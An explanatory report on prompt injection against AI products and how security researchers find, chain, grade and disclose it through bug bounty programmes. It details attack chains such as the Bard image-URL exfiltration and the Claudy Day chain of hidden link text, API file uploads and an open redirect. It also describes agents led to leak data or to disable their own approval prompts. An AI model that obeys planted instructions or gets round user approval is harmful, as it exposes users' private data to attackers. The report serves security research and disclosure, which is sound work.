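# Reporting prompt injection: bug bounties, partial findings and disclosure

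## Prompt injection, bug bounties and what "informational" means

Prompt injection is text that a language model treats as an instruction even though the text's author had no authority to instruct it. It affects products built on these models, such as chatbots, email assistants, coding tools and web browsers that act for their users. Outside security researchers look for it in products already in use and report what they find to the vendor, often through a bug bounty programme. These programmes are standing offers to pay for valid vulnerability reports under published rules. Many of the reports are accurate but describe something that harms nobody on its own. Programmes tend to label these "informational" and close them without payment.

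### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Suppose a recruiter's software pastes a CV into a prompt that asks a language model to score it against a job's requirements. If the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, the model may well comply. This example comes from David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

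In SQL injection, the older attack in that title, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the user's input apart so that the database can never interpret the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent. The developer's instruction and the candidate's CV reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model predicts the next token. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges.

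Modern models receive text inside role tags, which label it as coming from the developer, the user or an outside tool such as a web search. Developers train the models to give each role a different degree of authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well models distinguish these roles internally. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained classifiers to recognise each tag from the model's internal activity. When they put text written in the style of a user inside a tool tag, the classifiers mostly registered it as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The method needs access to a model's internals, so the direct measurements come from models with open weights, but the result fits what others have observed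 from outside. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering, but not a hard security boundary.

Added defences have not solved the problem either. In his series *Prompt injection*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) summarised a study in which 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaking. The originally reported attack success rates for most of the defences were near zero. Attackers who could adapt and try again got past most of them more than 90% of the time, and participants in a 500-person contest defeated them all. A vendor can lower the odds of a successful injection and limit the damage, but it cannot promise that none will work. Vendors and researchers disagree about whether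 an injection counts as a vulnerability before it has done any damage.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the product. Willison's example is a translation app whose developer has told the model to translate whatever the user enters into French. The user writes that they have changed their mind and would like a poem in the style of a pirate, and the app writes one. The user was allowed to supply text for translation, but not to change what the app does.

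In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instructions are in material that the model reads for a user, such as a web page, an email or a code comment. The hidden line in the CV is one example. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes another, in which a user asks an AI agent to deal with overnight emails, and one of them misleads the agent into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker. The victim is a user who asked for ordinary help and may never have seen the planted text. Most of the reports in the argument over partial findings concern indirect injection.

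Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past a model's safety training. For example, someone might get a chatbot to provide a recipe for an illegal drug by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. Willison (2024) complained that people kept calling this prompt injection. Under his definitions, reproduced in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text, and jailbreaking does not. In *How a Prompt Injection Vulnerability Led to Data Exfiltration*, an article for the bug bounty platform HackerOne, Sandeep Singh notes that people sometimes call direct injection jailbreaking. The label can matter to a researcher because programmes for AI applications often reject jailbreaks as a problem with the underlying model.

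Nobody has a good count of how much harm prompt injection does in practice. In August 2026 OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published a new list of the top ten risks in language model applications, and practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reported that it would have missed the list if the ranking had used only recorded incidents. OWASP says this is because companies fight injection hard, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but a simpler explanation, that few attackers use injection, fits the low count equally well. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique in significant numbers.

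### The path of a report

A vulnerability disclosure programme offers a published channel and rules for reporting but, unlike a bounty programme, no payment. Both normally expect coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the vendor first and publishes only after a fix or an agreed deadline. Many vendors run their programmes through a platform such as HackerOne, Bugcrowd or Intigriti, which hosts the reports. If the vendor pays for the service, the platform also supplies staff for triage, the first assessment of whether a report is valid, new and in scope, and of how severe the issue is.

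Four parties may therefore handle a single report. For example, a researcher might find that the AI assistant in a code-hosting service follows instructions hidden in a code comment. GitLab runs such a service and publishes its internal procedure for security reports of every kind, the *HackerOne Process*, which describes how a report is handled from start to finish.

The researcher submits the report through HackerOne, whose triage team tries to reproduce the behaviour and asks the researcher questions. A GitLab security engineer then takes over. The engineer usually trusts HackerOne's check but repeats it if the severity is unclear or the problem might go further than the report suggests. GitLab tells its engineers to write their own demonstration rather than run the researcher's, which could contain something malicious. If the finding is valid, the engineer scores its severity with CVSS,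 a standard formula, opens a confidential ticket and alerts the product manager and engineering manager responsible for the feature. The product team, which can change the code, gets involved only at this point. While the team works on a fix, GitLab must update the researcher at least once a month. GitLab closes the report once it has shipped the fix and paid the bounty, and may make the report public after 90 days. For findings that HackerOne rates medium or low, software opens the ticket and notifies the managers, and the security engineer checks the score afterwards.

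Other vendors handle reports differently. Intigriti's triagers can close a report as duplicate, informative or out of scope before the vendor's staff review it, according to the platform's *Submission states & close reasons*. Google receives around 200 reports a week through its own site. A security engineer decides whether to file a bug with the product team, and a panel then votes on the reward, usually within two or three weeks, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions*. The panel can still decide that the product is working as intended.

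### How reports end

The platforms use overlapping words for report outcomes but attach different consequences to them. HackerOne keeps a reputation score for each researcher, described in its *Report States*, and Intigriti keeps a ratio of valid reports. Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* sorts closed reports into accepted and rejected.

| Outcome | Meaning | Labels and consequences |
|---|---|---|
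| Accepted | The vendor confirms a vulnerability and means to fix it | HackerOne: "Triaged", then "Resolved" (+7 reputation). Bugcrowd: "Unresolved", then "Resolved" |
| Duplicate | Somebody has already reported the same flaw | Bugcrowd: takes the status of the earlier report. Intigriti: raises the researcher's ratio |
| Known issue | The vendor had already found the flaw itself | HackerOne: "Duplicate". Bugcrowd: the same, but the vendor must supply evidence. Google: "Won't fix" |
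| Not reproducible | The triager could not make the behaviour happen | Bugcrowd: a rejected status of its own. Intigriti: "Not Applicable" |
| Not applicable | The report shows no security problem in this product | HackerOne: −5 reputation. Intigriti: lowers the ratio |
| Informational | The report is accurate, but the vendor does not treat it as a vulnerability that needs a fix or a reward | HackerOne and Intigriti: "Informative", no change. Bugcrowd: counts as accepted. Google: "Won't fix" |

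"Not reproducible" is an awkward category for AI products, because a model can respond differently to the same text. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked half the time in testing. A triager who tried such an attack once would have had an even chance of seeing it fail.

Bugcrowd used to label informational reports "won't fix". It applied the phrase to reports that were technically true but did not matter in context, that another safeguard already covered, or whose risk the customer had chosen to accept. Bugcrowd gave the example of a report that researchers could link to any website from their public profiles, which seemed likely to attract spammers. It made no change because it already marked such links so that search engines would ignore them, and showed a profile only once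 its owner had made a valid submission. Bugcrowd dropped the old wording partly because some customers worried, for legal or compliance reasons, that "won't fix" implied a known defect they were refusing to repair. The new label is more neutral, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell a harmless report from a risk the vendor has accepted.

Intigriti distinguishes "accepted risk" from "informative". "Accepted risk" means a real vulnerability that the vendor leaves unfixed for business reasons, and it counts in the researcher's favour. "Informative" means a useful observation that does not amount to an exploitable vulnerability. Intigriti also warns its customers against using "informative" as a "kind rejection" of reports that deserve a worse label, which suggests that some do. On HackerOne, the label may not reflect a judgment at all, because a report is automatically closed as informative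 if a triager asks for more information and it stays in that state for more than 30 days.

Vendors can change their minds about a closed report. Google invites researchers who think it has made a mistake to explain why on the original report. If a new report shows that an earlier one, closed as informative, was a valid bug, GitLab reopens the earlier report and pays the second researcher for drawing attention to it again.

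### Partial findings and informational reports

A partial finding is a demonstrated behaviour that could form one part of an attack but does no harm alone. Partial findings are common in prompt injection because an attacker needs two things to steal data, which OpenAI calls a source and a sink. A source is a way to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending a message.

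Singh describes an early attack on Google's assistant Bard that had both. Three researchers, Joseph Thacker, Johann Rehberger and Kai Greshake, hid an instruction in a shared Google document. When a victim used Bard with that document, the instruction made Bard write the victim's data into the web address of an image, and loading the image sent the data out. A browser rule might have blocked images from unfamiliar servers, so the researchers routed the request through Google's scripting service, which copied the data into a document they could read. They reported the complete attack chain on 19 September 2023, and Google confirmed a fix a month later.

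If the researchers had stopped earlier, they would have had much less to show. Steering Bard's answer with a document gives an attacker nothing unless the answer can be sent out of the chat, and users want a chatbot to display images from the web. Both behaviours were real and reproducible, but each alone would have been a partial finding.

"Partial" and "informational" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. "Partial" describes what a finding can do, which depends on the rest of the product and may change when the vendor adds a feature. "Informational" records a triager's decision, based on the evidence in the report and the programme's rules. The two often coincide, but neither implies the other. A link in a chain can be a recognised vulnerability. When one report to GitLab combines several new vulnerabilities, the company scores each of them as well as the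 chain, and each can receive its own CVE, the public identifier by which users and scanning tools track a vulnerability. Many informational reports, such as the one about Bugcrowd's profile links, never lead to a more serious attack. The number of informational closures is therefore a poor measure of how many dangerous links vendors have overlooked, because it also includes harmless reports, accepted risks and reports that lapsed.

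The label affects who hears about a finding. By default, HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* make a resolved report public within 30 days of either side requesting disclosure, unless the other objects. This default does not cover reports closed as informative. Google publishes only fixed reports on its bug hunters' site. GitLab usually cancels a request to disclose an informative report and suggests a public ticket instead, but generally agrees to disclose if the researcher insists. A partial finding closed as informational may therefore leave no public record, so anyone who later finds the same behaviour, whether researcher or attacker, would have no earlier report to build on.

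Timing can also affect the reward. If a researcher reports a chain to GitLab that includes an already disclosed vulnerability, only the new links qualify for a bounty based on the combined severity. A researcher whose finding is real but harmless on its own can report it now, though the vendor will probably close the report without payment. The researcher can also save the finding, which bug hunters would call a gadget, until a second weakness completes the chain. If the vendor has already declined to act, the researcher can publish the finding.

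## How outside researchers test an AI product and build an attack chain

Researchers who look for prompt injection test the whole product, including the software that gives the model documents to read and tools to use. SpecterOps' *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* (2026), an interview on a security firm's website, describes the usual target as a web chatbot that may also connect to email, internal data or code repositories. The chatbot is the front end to a chain of accounts, access tokens and permissions, and the permissions determine how much damage an injection can do.

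Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a stranger's email can make an AI email assistant leak the user's other messages. The assistant can search the inbox, open web pages and display images. The researcher would read the programme's rules, set up accounts, map the product, test each step of a possible attack, combine the steps and write a report.

### Rules and test accounts

A programme's policy lists the products and the kinds of flaw it accepts. Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026, for example, excludes jailbreaks, phishing and other social engineering, and attacks that overload a service. According to the policy, Anthropic is also reworking how its coding tool, Claude Code, asks users for permission to run commands, and will probably close reports of ways around the current version as duplicates.

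The researcher then opens at least two accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim. Anthropic requires researchers to register with their HackerOne email address and add their HackerOne name to every request, which helps it confirm their reports. OpenAI requires any victim account to be a test account that the researcher owns, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*.

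The victim's account needs data worth stealing, so the researcher might add an invented email about a medical appointment, with a random code in it. If the code later appears in the logs of a server the researcher controls, the data has left the account, and no real person has lost anything.

### Mapping the product

The researcher next lists every place where untrusted text enters, what private data the model can reach, and how its output or actions can reach outside the product. A good starting point is the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Thacker, one of the three researchers behind the Bard attack, recommends extracting it whenever possible because it often reveals what the application can do.

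Johann Rehberger, another of the three, works the same way. In *AI Kill Chain in Action*, on his blog Embrace the Red, he recounts how he read the system prompt of Devin, Cognition's coding agent, and noticed a tool that makes a program on Devin's machine reachable from the internet. The tool is meant to let users try out a website that Devin has built. Rehberger realised that planted text might get Devin to use it to publish the machine's files. He found a similar tool in another agent, Manus, by the same method, which he describes in *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*.

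Untrusted text can enter through anything an outsider can write to, including emails, web pages, shared documents and support tickets. Thacker gives the less obvious example of an application that reads server logs for errors and opens tickets for the staff. An attacker would have to cause an error whose text contained the injection, which is unlikely, but could then create tickets inside the company.

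The ways data can leave a product are often harder to spot. An image can carry data out in its web address, as in the Bard attack. A link can do the same if the user clicks it, or without a click on some chat platforms that load link previews. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) reviews a series of reports that Rehberger published daily in August 2025. Several of the attacks sent data out through channels that the vendor had approved. ChatGPT loaded images only from listed domains, but one of these belonged to a cloud service where anyone could rent storage and read its access logs. Claude Code ran a few network diagnostic commands without asking the user, and the domain name lookups they made could pass data to whoever ran the domain's server.

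### Two checklists for finding the missing link

Once the map is complete, the researcher can check it against what an attack needs. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the best-known checklist: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and external communication that could carry data to an attacker. A product that combines all three is open to data theft.

An email assistant's inbox supplies both the private data and the untrusted content, since anyone can send the user an email. The researcher therefore concentrates on finding a way to send the data to an attacker. If the assistant follows planted instructions but cannot load outside images, open links or send messages, the researcher has a partial finding and knows that a way to send data out would complete it. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found attacks of this kind,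 and says that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. The model could still be open to injection after such a fix.

The trifecta describes only data theft, but an agent can also do harm by deleting files or running an attacker's program. Rehberger's AI Kill Chain covers these cases too. It has three steps: a prompt injection reaches the model, the model becomes the attacker's confused deputy, and the product runs a tool without asking a person. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), Rehberger's paper on more than two dozen vulnerabilities in AI coding agents, presents this sequence as a pattern that recurred across vendors.

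The third step matters because many products rely on the user to approve each action. If the email assistant shows a draft and waits for the user to press "send", the researcher has the first two steps but still needs a way past the approval. Rehberger found one in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Coding tools ordinarily have permission to edit files, and Copilot could edit its own settings file without approval. One of those settings turned off approval for everything else.

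Other checklists cover more of what an attacker does after the first success. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) argues that prompt injection has grown into a multistep attack resembling malware. Its seven steps include persistence and movement to other systems. The shorter lists are usually enough to show someone testing a single product what is missing.

### Testing each link, many times

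When a complete attack fails, it can be hard to tell which part went wrong, so the researcher tests each part separately. They email the victim's account a harmless instruction with an obvious effect, such as adding a joke to the summary, to see whether the assistant follows it. They ask the assistant directly to find the planted medical email to see whether it can access it. To see whether data could get out, they ask the assistant to display an image from a server they control and check whether the request arrives.

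An attack that an AI product refuses may still work in another form. Devin at first refused to carry out Rehberger's instructions, but it complied when he split the task between two web pages. The first page had Devin start a server that gave access to its files. The second had it open that server to the internet and send out the address through an image, using a weakness Rehberger had described the day before.

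Models also answer differently each time, so one attempt is weak evidence of how reliably an attack works. Suppose the attack on the email assistant has three links, each of which works 80% of the time, independently of the others. The whole attack then works about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512), just above the 50% that OpenAI (2026) requires for agent hijacks in its safety bounty programme. With five such links, it would work about 33% of the time. For a three-link attack to work 80% of the time, each link would have to work about 93% of the time.

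The links may well affect one another. A model that has accepted the first planted instruction might be more likely to accept the next, or the second request might make the attack more obvious. The chain would work 80% of the time if the three links always failed on the same occasions, but only 40% of the time if they never did. The separate rates therefore cannot replace repeated trials of the complete chain.

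The number of trials matters too. Four successes in five attempts is a rate of 80%, but on a standard 95% confidence interval the true rate could be between 28% and 99%. Sixteen successes in 20 attempts is the same rate, but the interval narrows to between 56% and 94%. Too few trials can also hide a route that works. If a route succeeds one time in five, a researcher who gives up after five attempts will miss it about a third of the time.

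An attacker needs reliability less, so a low success rate does not make the product safe. Someone who can try the 51% attack three times on the same person has an 88% chance of at least one success, if the tries are independent.

### Claudy Day: three flaws in one attack

*Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026) describes an attack chain against Anthropic's chatbot Claude.ai that Luz's company, Oasis Security, named Claudy Day. Oasis sells access controls for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, but the report describes each step in enough detail for readers to assess it. The researchers wanted an attack that would work on a default account, with no email or other service connected. The private data in this attack was the user's conversation history, which Claude can search.

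The attack chain began with a feature that lets a link open Claude with text already in the chat box, ready for the user to send. Oasis found that the box didn't show certain formatting tags, but Claude still received them and any text inside them. In a harmless demonstration, the user saw a request to summarise the news, but Claude also received a request for ten jokes about horses.

A way to send data out was harder to find. Claude ran code in a sandbox, a closed environment that could contact only a short list of approved servers. Claude also had a tool for opening web pages, but it refused to open suspicious addresses. The tool was also unavailable until the second message, and the injection arrived in the first.

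One of the approved servers was Anthropic's own API, the interface through which programs use Claude. The researchers first considered having Claude send the stolen text there as a prompt, using an attacker's access key, but Anthropic does not let account holders read the prompts that arrive under their keys. They used the API's file storage as the exfiltration channel instead. Claude could upload a conversation to the attacker's account, and the attacker could then ask Claude for the file's contents. The researchers presented the upload as a programming exercise to get Claude to cooperate.

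The third flaw was an open redirect on claude.com, so a link beginning with that trusted domain could forward a visitor to any other site. Google Ads checks that the domain an advert displays matches the domain of its link. An attacker could therefore deliver the prepared chat through a search advert that displayed claude.com.

| Flaw | What it allowed alone | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a chat link | An outsider could add instructions that the user did not see before sending | A way to get data out of a default account, and a convincing way to deliver the link |
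| File uploads through the API | Claude could put a file into any account whose key it had | A way to instruct Claude in another person's session |
| Open redirect on claude.com | A link or advert could show a trusted name and lead to any site | Any influence over Claude or access to its data |

The first two flaws were enough to steal a conversation from someone who opened the link and sent the message. The redirect made many more people likely to do so, because the victim only had to search for Claude and click what looked like the official result. An attacker could also use Google's advertising tools to target a region, an industry or a list of email addresses.

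In SecurityBuzz's *Researchers Say Claude Flaws Could Be Chained to Silently Exfiltrate User Data*, Andrew Bolster of the software security company Black Duck matched the attack to the lethal trifecta, with the chat link as the untrusted content. The trifecta describes a product's capabilities and not how an attacker brings a victim to the product, so it doesn't cover the redirect. A researcher who relied on the trifecta alone might not have looked for the redirect, or might have dismissed it as unrelated to AI.

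The victim still had to press Enter, and the hidden text became visible in the conversation afterwards, so Oasis overstates a little when it calls the theft silent. Luz writes that the instructions worked consistently but doesn't give the number of trials. The redirect and the invisible tags were ordinary web flaws that should behave the same way each time, so the chain's reliability depended mostly on whether Claude followed the instructions.

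When Oasis published the chain, Anthropic had fixed the hidden text and was still working on the other two flaws. That fix broke the chain, but the remaining flaws could still be used in another. Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* describes a new entry point the company found later. A link could open Claude's desktop application and submit a prompt immediately, so the victim no longer had to press Enter. Combined with the file uploads and the redirect, this made a second complete attack.

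The second attack could also do more damage. Some users had installed an extension that let Claude edit files on their computers if they approved each change. The researchers left an instruction that took effect only when the user later asked Claude to write some code. The user would expect the permission request and approve it, and the resulting program would contain the attacker's addition. Anthropic has since fixed the automatic submission and the delivery method. Another researcher had independently reported the automatic submission, so Oasis's report was a duplicate.

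### Writing the report

The report has to let someone else repeat the attack. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks for the type and severity of the flaw, its location, the steps to reproduce it, a proof of concept such as a script or screen recording, the potential impact and any suggested fix. Because a model's answers vary, Thacker advises researchers to always include screenshots and video. For the same reason, it helps to give the date, the settings, the number of attempts and how many succeeded.

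Thacker also warns that companies dismiss many AI reports because the real-world impact is unclear. The impact is clearer when the researcher states who loses what, as in "Anyone who knows a user's address can read that user's other emails", instead of only describing a behaviour, as in "The assistant follows instructions in emails". He recommends explaining why the company receiving the report is the one that can fix the problem. For example, the developer of the email assistant can block outside images, but may be unable to retrain the underlying model if it bought the model from another company.

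A researcher with an attack chain must also decide whether to send one report or several. In its bounty policy, Anthropic asks for one vulnerability per report unless the researcher needs to chain several to demonstrate impact. Anthropic also requires a working proof of concept and may close theoretical reports written by AI as "not applicable".

### Proving harm without harming anyone

Programmes want evidence that an attack could hurt someone other than the attacker, but forbid researchers to hurt anyone while gathering it. Anthropic tells researchers to exploit a flaw no further than is "minimally required" to prove it exists. Researchers must not attack other people's accounts, read other people's data or keep any data they collect.

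Test accounts resolve most of this conflict. In a chain like Claudy Day, the researcher can own both the Claude account from which the conversation is stolen and the API account that receives it. Anthropic's policy still says that researchers will not "exfiltrate, download, or otherwise retain" any data they collect. Read literally, this could forbid even taking a made-up email from the researcher's own account, though the rest of the policy suggests that Anthropic is concerned about other people's data. Anthropic invites questions about whether research fits its guidelines, so a researcher in doubt can ask before running the test.

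Researchers can't show some kinds of harm with test accounts. To find out how many people would click a false advert, a researcher would have to deceive strangers. Luz instead showed the advert's settings and a preview. A flaw that mixes up customers' data is harder still to demonstrate, because proving it means seeing someone else's information. In 2024, OpenAI's bounty rules required researchers who saw such data to stop testing, report it at once and delete all copies. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's 2026 safety programme follows the rules of its security bounty, with some additions.

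A researcher who follows these rules may have to stop after seeing one stranger's record. They can then report that the record appeared, but not how many others are exposed. The vendor can find out, since it may lawfully examine its own logs and databases. A programme can reasonably demand proof that a flaw exists and a credible account of the harm, but researchers would have to break its rules to prove the full extent.

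### What safe harbour covers

Testing someone else's system can expose a researcher to legal action, because many anti-hacking laws are broad enough to cover well-meant work. A safe harbour is a company's statement that it authorises good-faith research and will not take legal action over it. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith security research under the country's main anti-hacking law. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the department's policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research.

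In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. They also promise to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work. The exemptions matter because, as Stanford HAI notes, AI companies have often used their terms of service to block safety research and have suspended researchers who reported flaws.

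HackerOne's new AI safe harbour covers tests of how a model behaves, including unintended outputs and attempts to bypass its safety measures. The older "Gold Standard" safe harbour covers traditional systems such as websites and APIs. A programme can adopt either or both. The older one is on by default for new programmes, but a company has to opt in to the AI version. A chain like Claudy Day falls under both, since an open redirect is a traditional web flaw and steering Claude is a test of model behaviour. If a programme has adopted only one, a researcher may be unsure how far the protection extends. Neither changes a programme's scope, so a researcher could have legal protection for a test that earns no bounty.

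Companies also write their own terms, which vary. GitHub promises not to sue researchers or notify law enforcement over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy. Anthropic's bounty policy protects researchers who make a good-faith effort, but Anthropic decides what qualifies "in our sole determination". HackerOne advises against letting a company alone decide whether research was in good faith, and says the two sides should turn to established best practice if they cannot agree. Anthropic's guidelines also require researchers to keep a vulnerability confidential until they have the company's written confirmation, so someone who publishes without it might lose the protection.

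A company's promise does not bind anyone else. HackerOne's AI safe harbour covers only systems the adopting company owns or controls, and Anthropic's disclosure policy excludes third-party systems. Tests of indirect injection often involve several companies, because the planted text may sit on one company's service and the model on another's. OpenAI requires tests of MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, to comply with the terms of any third party involved. In Claudy Day, the advert would have run on Google's network, and a promise from Anthropic would not have protected the researcher from Google.

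## How bounty programmes grade a prompt injection report

Bug bounty programmes that accept prompt injection reports mostly grade them by what an attacker could do with the injection. A report showing that a planted email can make an assistant write a misleading summary will probably earn little or nothing, but it may earn thousands of dollars if the email can make the assistant send the user's messages to a stranger. Programmes differ in how much they pay, and most refuse to pay for attacks they already know about, even if the attacks work.

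### Which vendors have rules for AI reports

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities and found no public way to report a vulnerability to 96 of them (36%). They took the companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, then searched company websites, bounty platforms and the wider web for each one's policy. About 40% of the companies ran a bug bounty programme and 16% ran a vulnerability disclosure programme. The other 21 companies offered only an email address or similar contact.

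Of the companies studied, 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. To check the method, two of them first coded the same 100 passages independently and agreed closely. Policies that named prompt injection put it in scope 10 times and out of scope 4 times. Jailbreaking was in scope 3 times and out of scope 8 times. Unauthorised access to data was in scope all 9 times it appeared.

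A vendor that rewards reports of any customer data theft may well accept one in which a prompt injection caused the theft, even if its policy never mentions AI. The 18% figure therefore understates the share of vendors that would consider such a report. It is more informative about partial findings, because a researcher who has not yet stolen any data cannot rely on a general rule about data theft.

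Programmes that put prompt injection out of scope can also treat most reports the same way as those that put it in scope, because both may require demonstrable harm. Piao and colleagues identified nine companies that actively supported AI reports, and five of these made exceptions to their exclusions for demonstrable harm. Priceline, for example, would pay for an AI issue that someone could exploit "in a meaningful way". Eight vendors gave insufficient demonstrable impact as a reason for excluding AI findings.

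The study covers policies up to August 2025, and these policies change often. The researchers counted 205 AI-related changes by 46 vendors since 2018, and more than half of those changes were to scope or eligibility. Google and OpenAI have launched new programmes for AI reports since the study ended.

### How severity depends on the result

Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems ties each rating to a result. It defines prompt injection as the ability to inject instructions that cause unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact". Under this definition, planted text that changes a model's behaviour without any security impact does not count as prompt injection.

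Microsoft rates an injection as critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click at least once, the rating falls to important. Microsoft lists influence over the model's output separately and gives it neither rating. It treats the scale as a guideline and also considers how easy an attack is to carry out.

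The classification also states that extracting a system prompt is not a vulnerability. Extracting one can lead to a serious finding, as it did with Devin, but under Microsoft's rules the extraction alone earns no bounty. Microsoft does rate extracting another user's input as important if the input is confidential.

The injection must also harm someone other than the attacker. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer versions of its AI assistant, excludes injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker. A user who persuades Copilot to ignore its instructions and write a poem has affected only their own chat. An email containing an injection that changes Copilot's summary for another person does affect that person, but the researcher still has to show that the change matters to their security.

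Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program, which it launched in October 2025, also sorts reports by result. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it accepts attacks that:

- change a victim's account or data
- leak sensitive information without the user's approval
- steal a model's parameters
- persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment
- turn on server-side features without authorisation
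- cause a lasting denial of service
- help with phishing by planting persistent web code that other users see on a Google site.

SecurityWeek also reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope for Google's programme. CyberScoop reported that Google has since paid for a prompt injection attack on its coding tool Antigravity, so the exclusion cannot apply to every attack that uses prompt injection. Google probably means that an injection earns nothing unless it leads to one of the results on the list. Google directs complaints about what a model says to the feedback button inside each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that this records the context and model version, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour.

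OpenAI divides reports between two programmes. The Security Bug Bounty takes conventional vulnerabilities, such as a flaw that gives users access to data beyond their permissions. The Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, takes abuse and safety risks that may not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. It covers indirect injection if, at least 50% of the time, the attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or take a harmful action. For harmful actions that the programme does not list, a report must show "plausible and material harm".

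ITPro reported that the Safety Bug Bounty also requires an issue that OpenAI can address through a clear set of recommended steps, and that OpenAI does not reward requests for general product improvements. This favours reports about a particular exfiltration channel, such as ChatGPT loading images from an attacker's server, because the researcher can recommend that OpenAI block the server or the type of request. A researcher who has shown only that the model sometimes follows instructions on a web page may have nothing more specific to recommend than a better model.

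Anthropic's requirement for a working proof of concept also favours complete attacks. Its policy lets researchers report a chain of vulnerabilities together, so someone who finds a chain like Claudy Day can show the stolen conversation instead of asking Anthropic to assess the hidden text, the file upload and the redirect separately.

### What the grades pay

Bounty amounts for the consumer versions of Copilot depend on severity and the quality of the report. Microsoft classifies prompt injection as "inference manipulation", its term for attacks that manipulate a model's responses without changing the model.

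| Severity | High-quality report | Medium-quality report | Low-quality report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | $8,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Important | $4,000 | $2,500 | $1,250 |
| Moderate | $1,000 | $500 | $250 |
| Low | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A well-written report of a one-click attack can earn twice as much as a poor report of a zero-click attack. To help with triage, Microsoft asks researchers to describe how an attacker would deliver the attack and to include the conversation's ID, which they can get by typing a command into the chat.

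Microsoft began paying for moderate findings in consumer Copilot products in February 2025. *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* announced rewards of up to $5,000, on the grounds that even moderate vulnerabilities can have significant implications. In the current reward table, only code injection and one other type of conventional flaw can earn that much at moderate severity, while a moderate prompt injection earns $1,000 at most. The change still matters to a researcher whose finding falls short of data theft, because the programme would previously have paid nothing for it if it was rated moderate.

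From 17 February to 18 March 2026, Microsoft ran a separate programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, open only to participants in a hacking event called Zero Day Quest. Microsoft offered the same amounts for critical and important injections as in the consumer programme. A moderate injection could have earned $1,000 in the consumer product but nothing in the workplace one, although employees may have more sensitive documents for an attacker to steal.

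An injection might also qualify under a category that pays more. In the consumer programme, a high-quality report of critical information disclosure earns $12,000, and critical code injection earns $30,000. If a report qualifies for more than one award, Microsoft pays the highest. A researcher who uses an injection to steal data therefore has a reason to report the theft as information disclosure, although Microsoft decides how to classify it.

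Google's rewards depend on the result of the attack and on which of three tiers the product is in. SecurityWeek reported a top reward of $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as the Gemini app or the AI features of Google Search. The same attack on a standard product, such as the coding agent Jules, can earn up to $15,000. Stealing sensitive data can earn up to $15,000 in either of these tiers and $10,000 in the third. Outstanding reports can earn up to $30,000 in total, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. For flagship products, Google thus pays more for a harmful action than for data theft, whereas Microsoft's scale rates the two equally.

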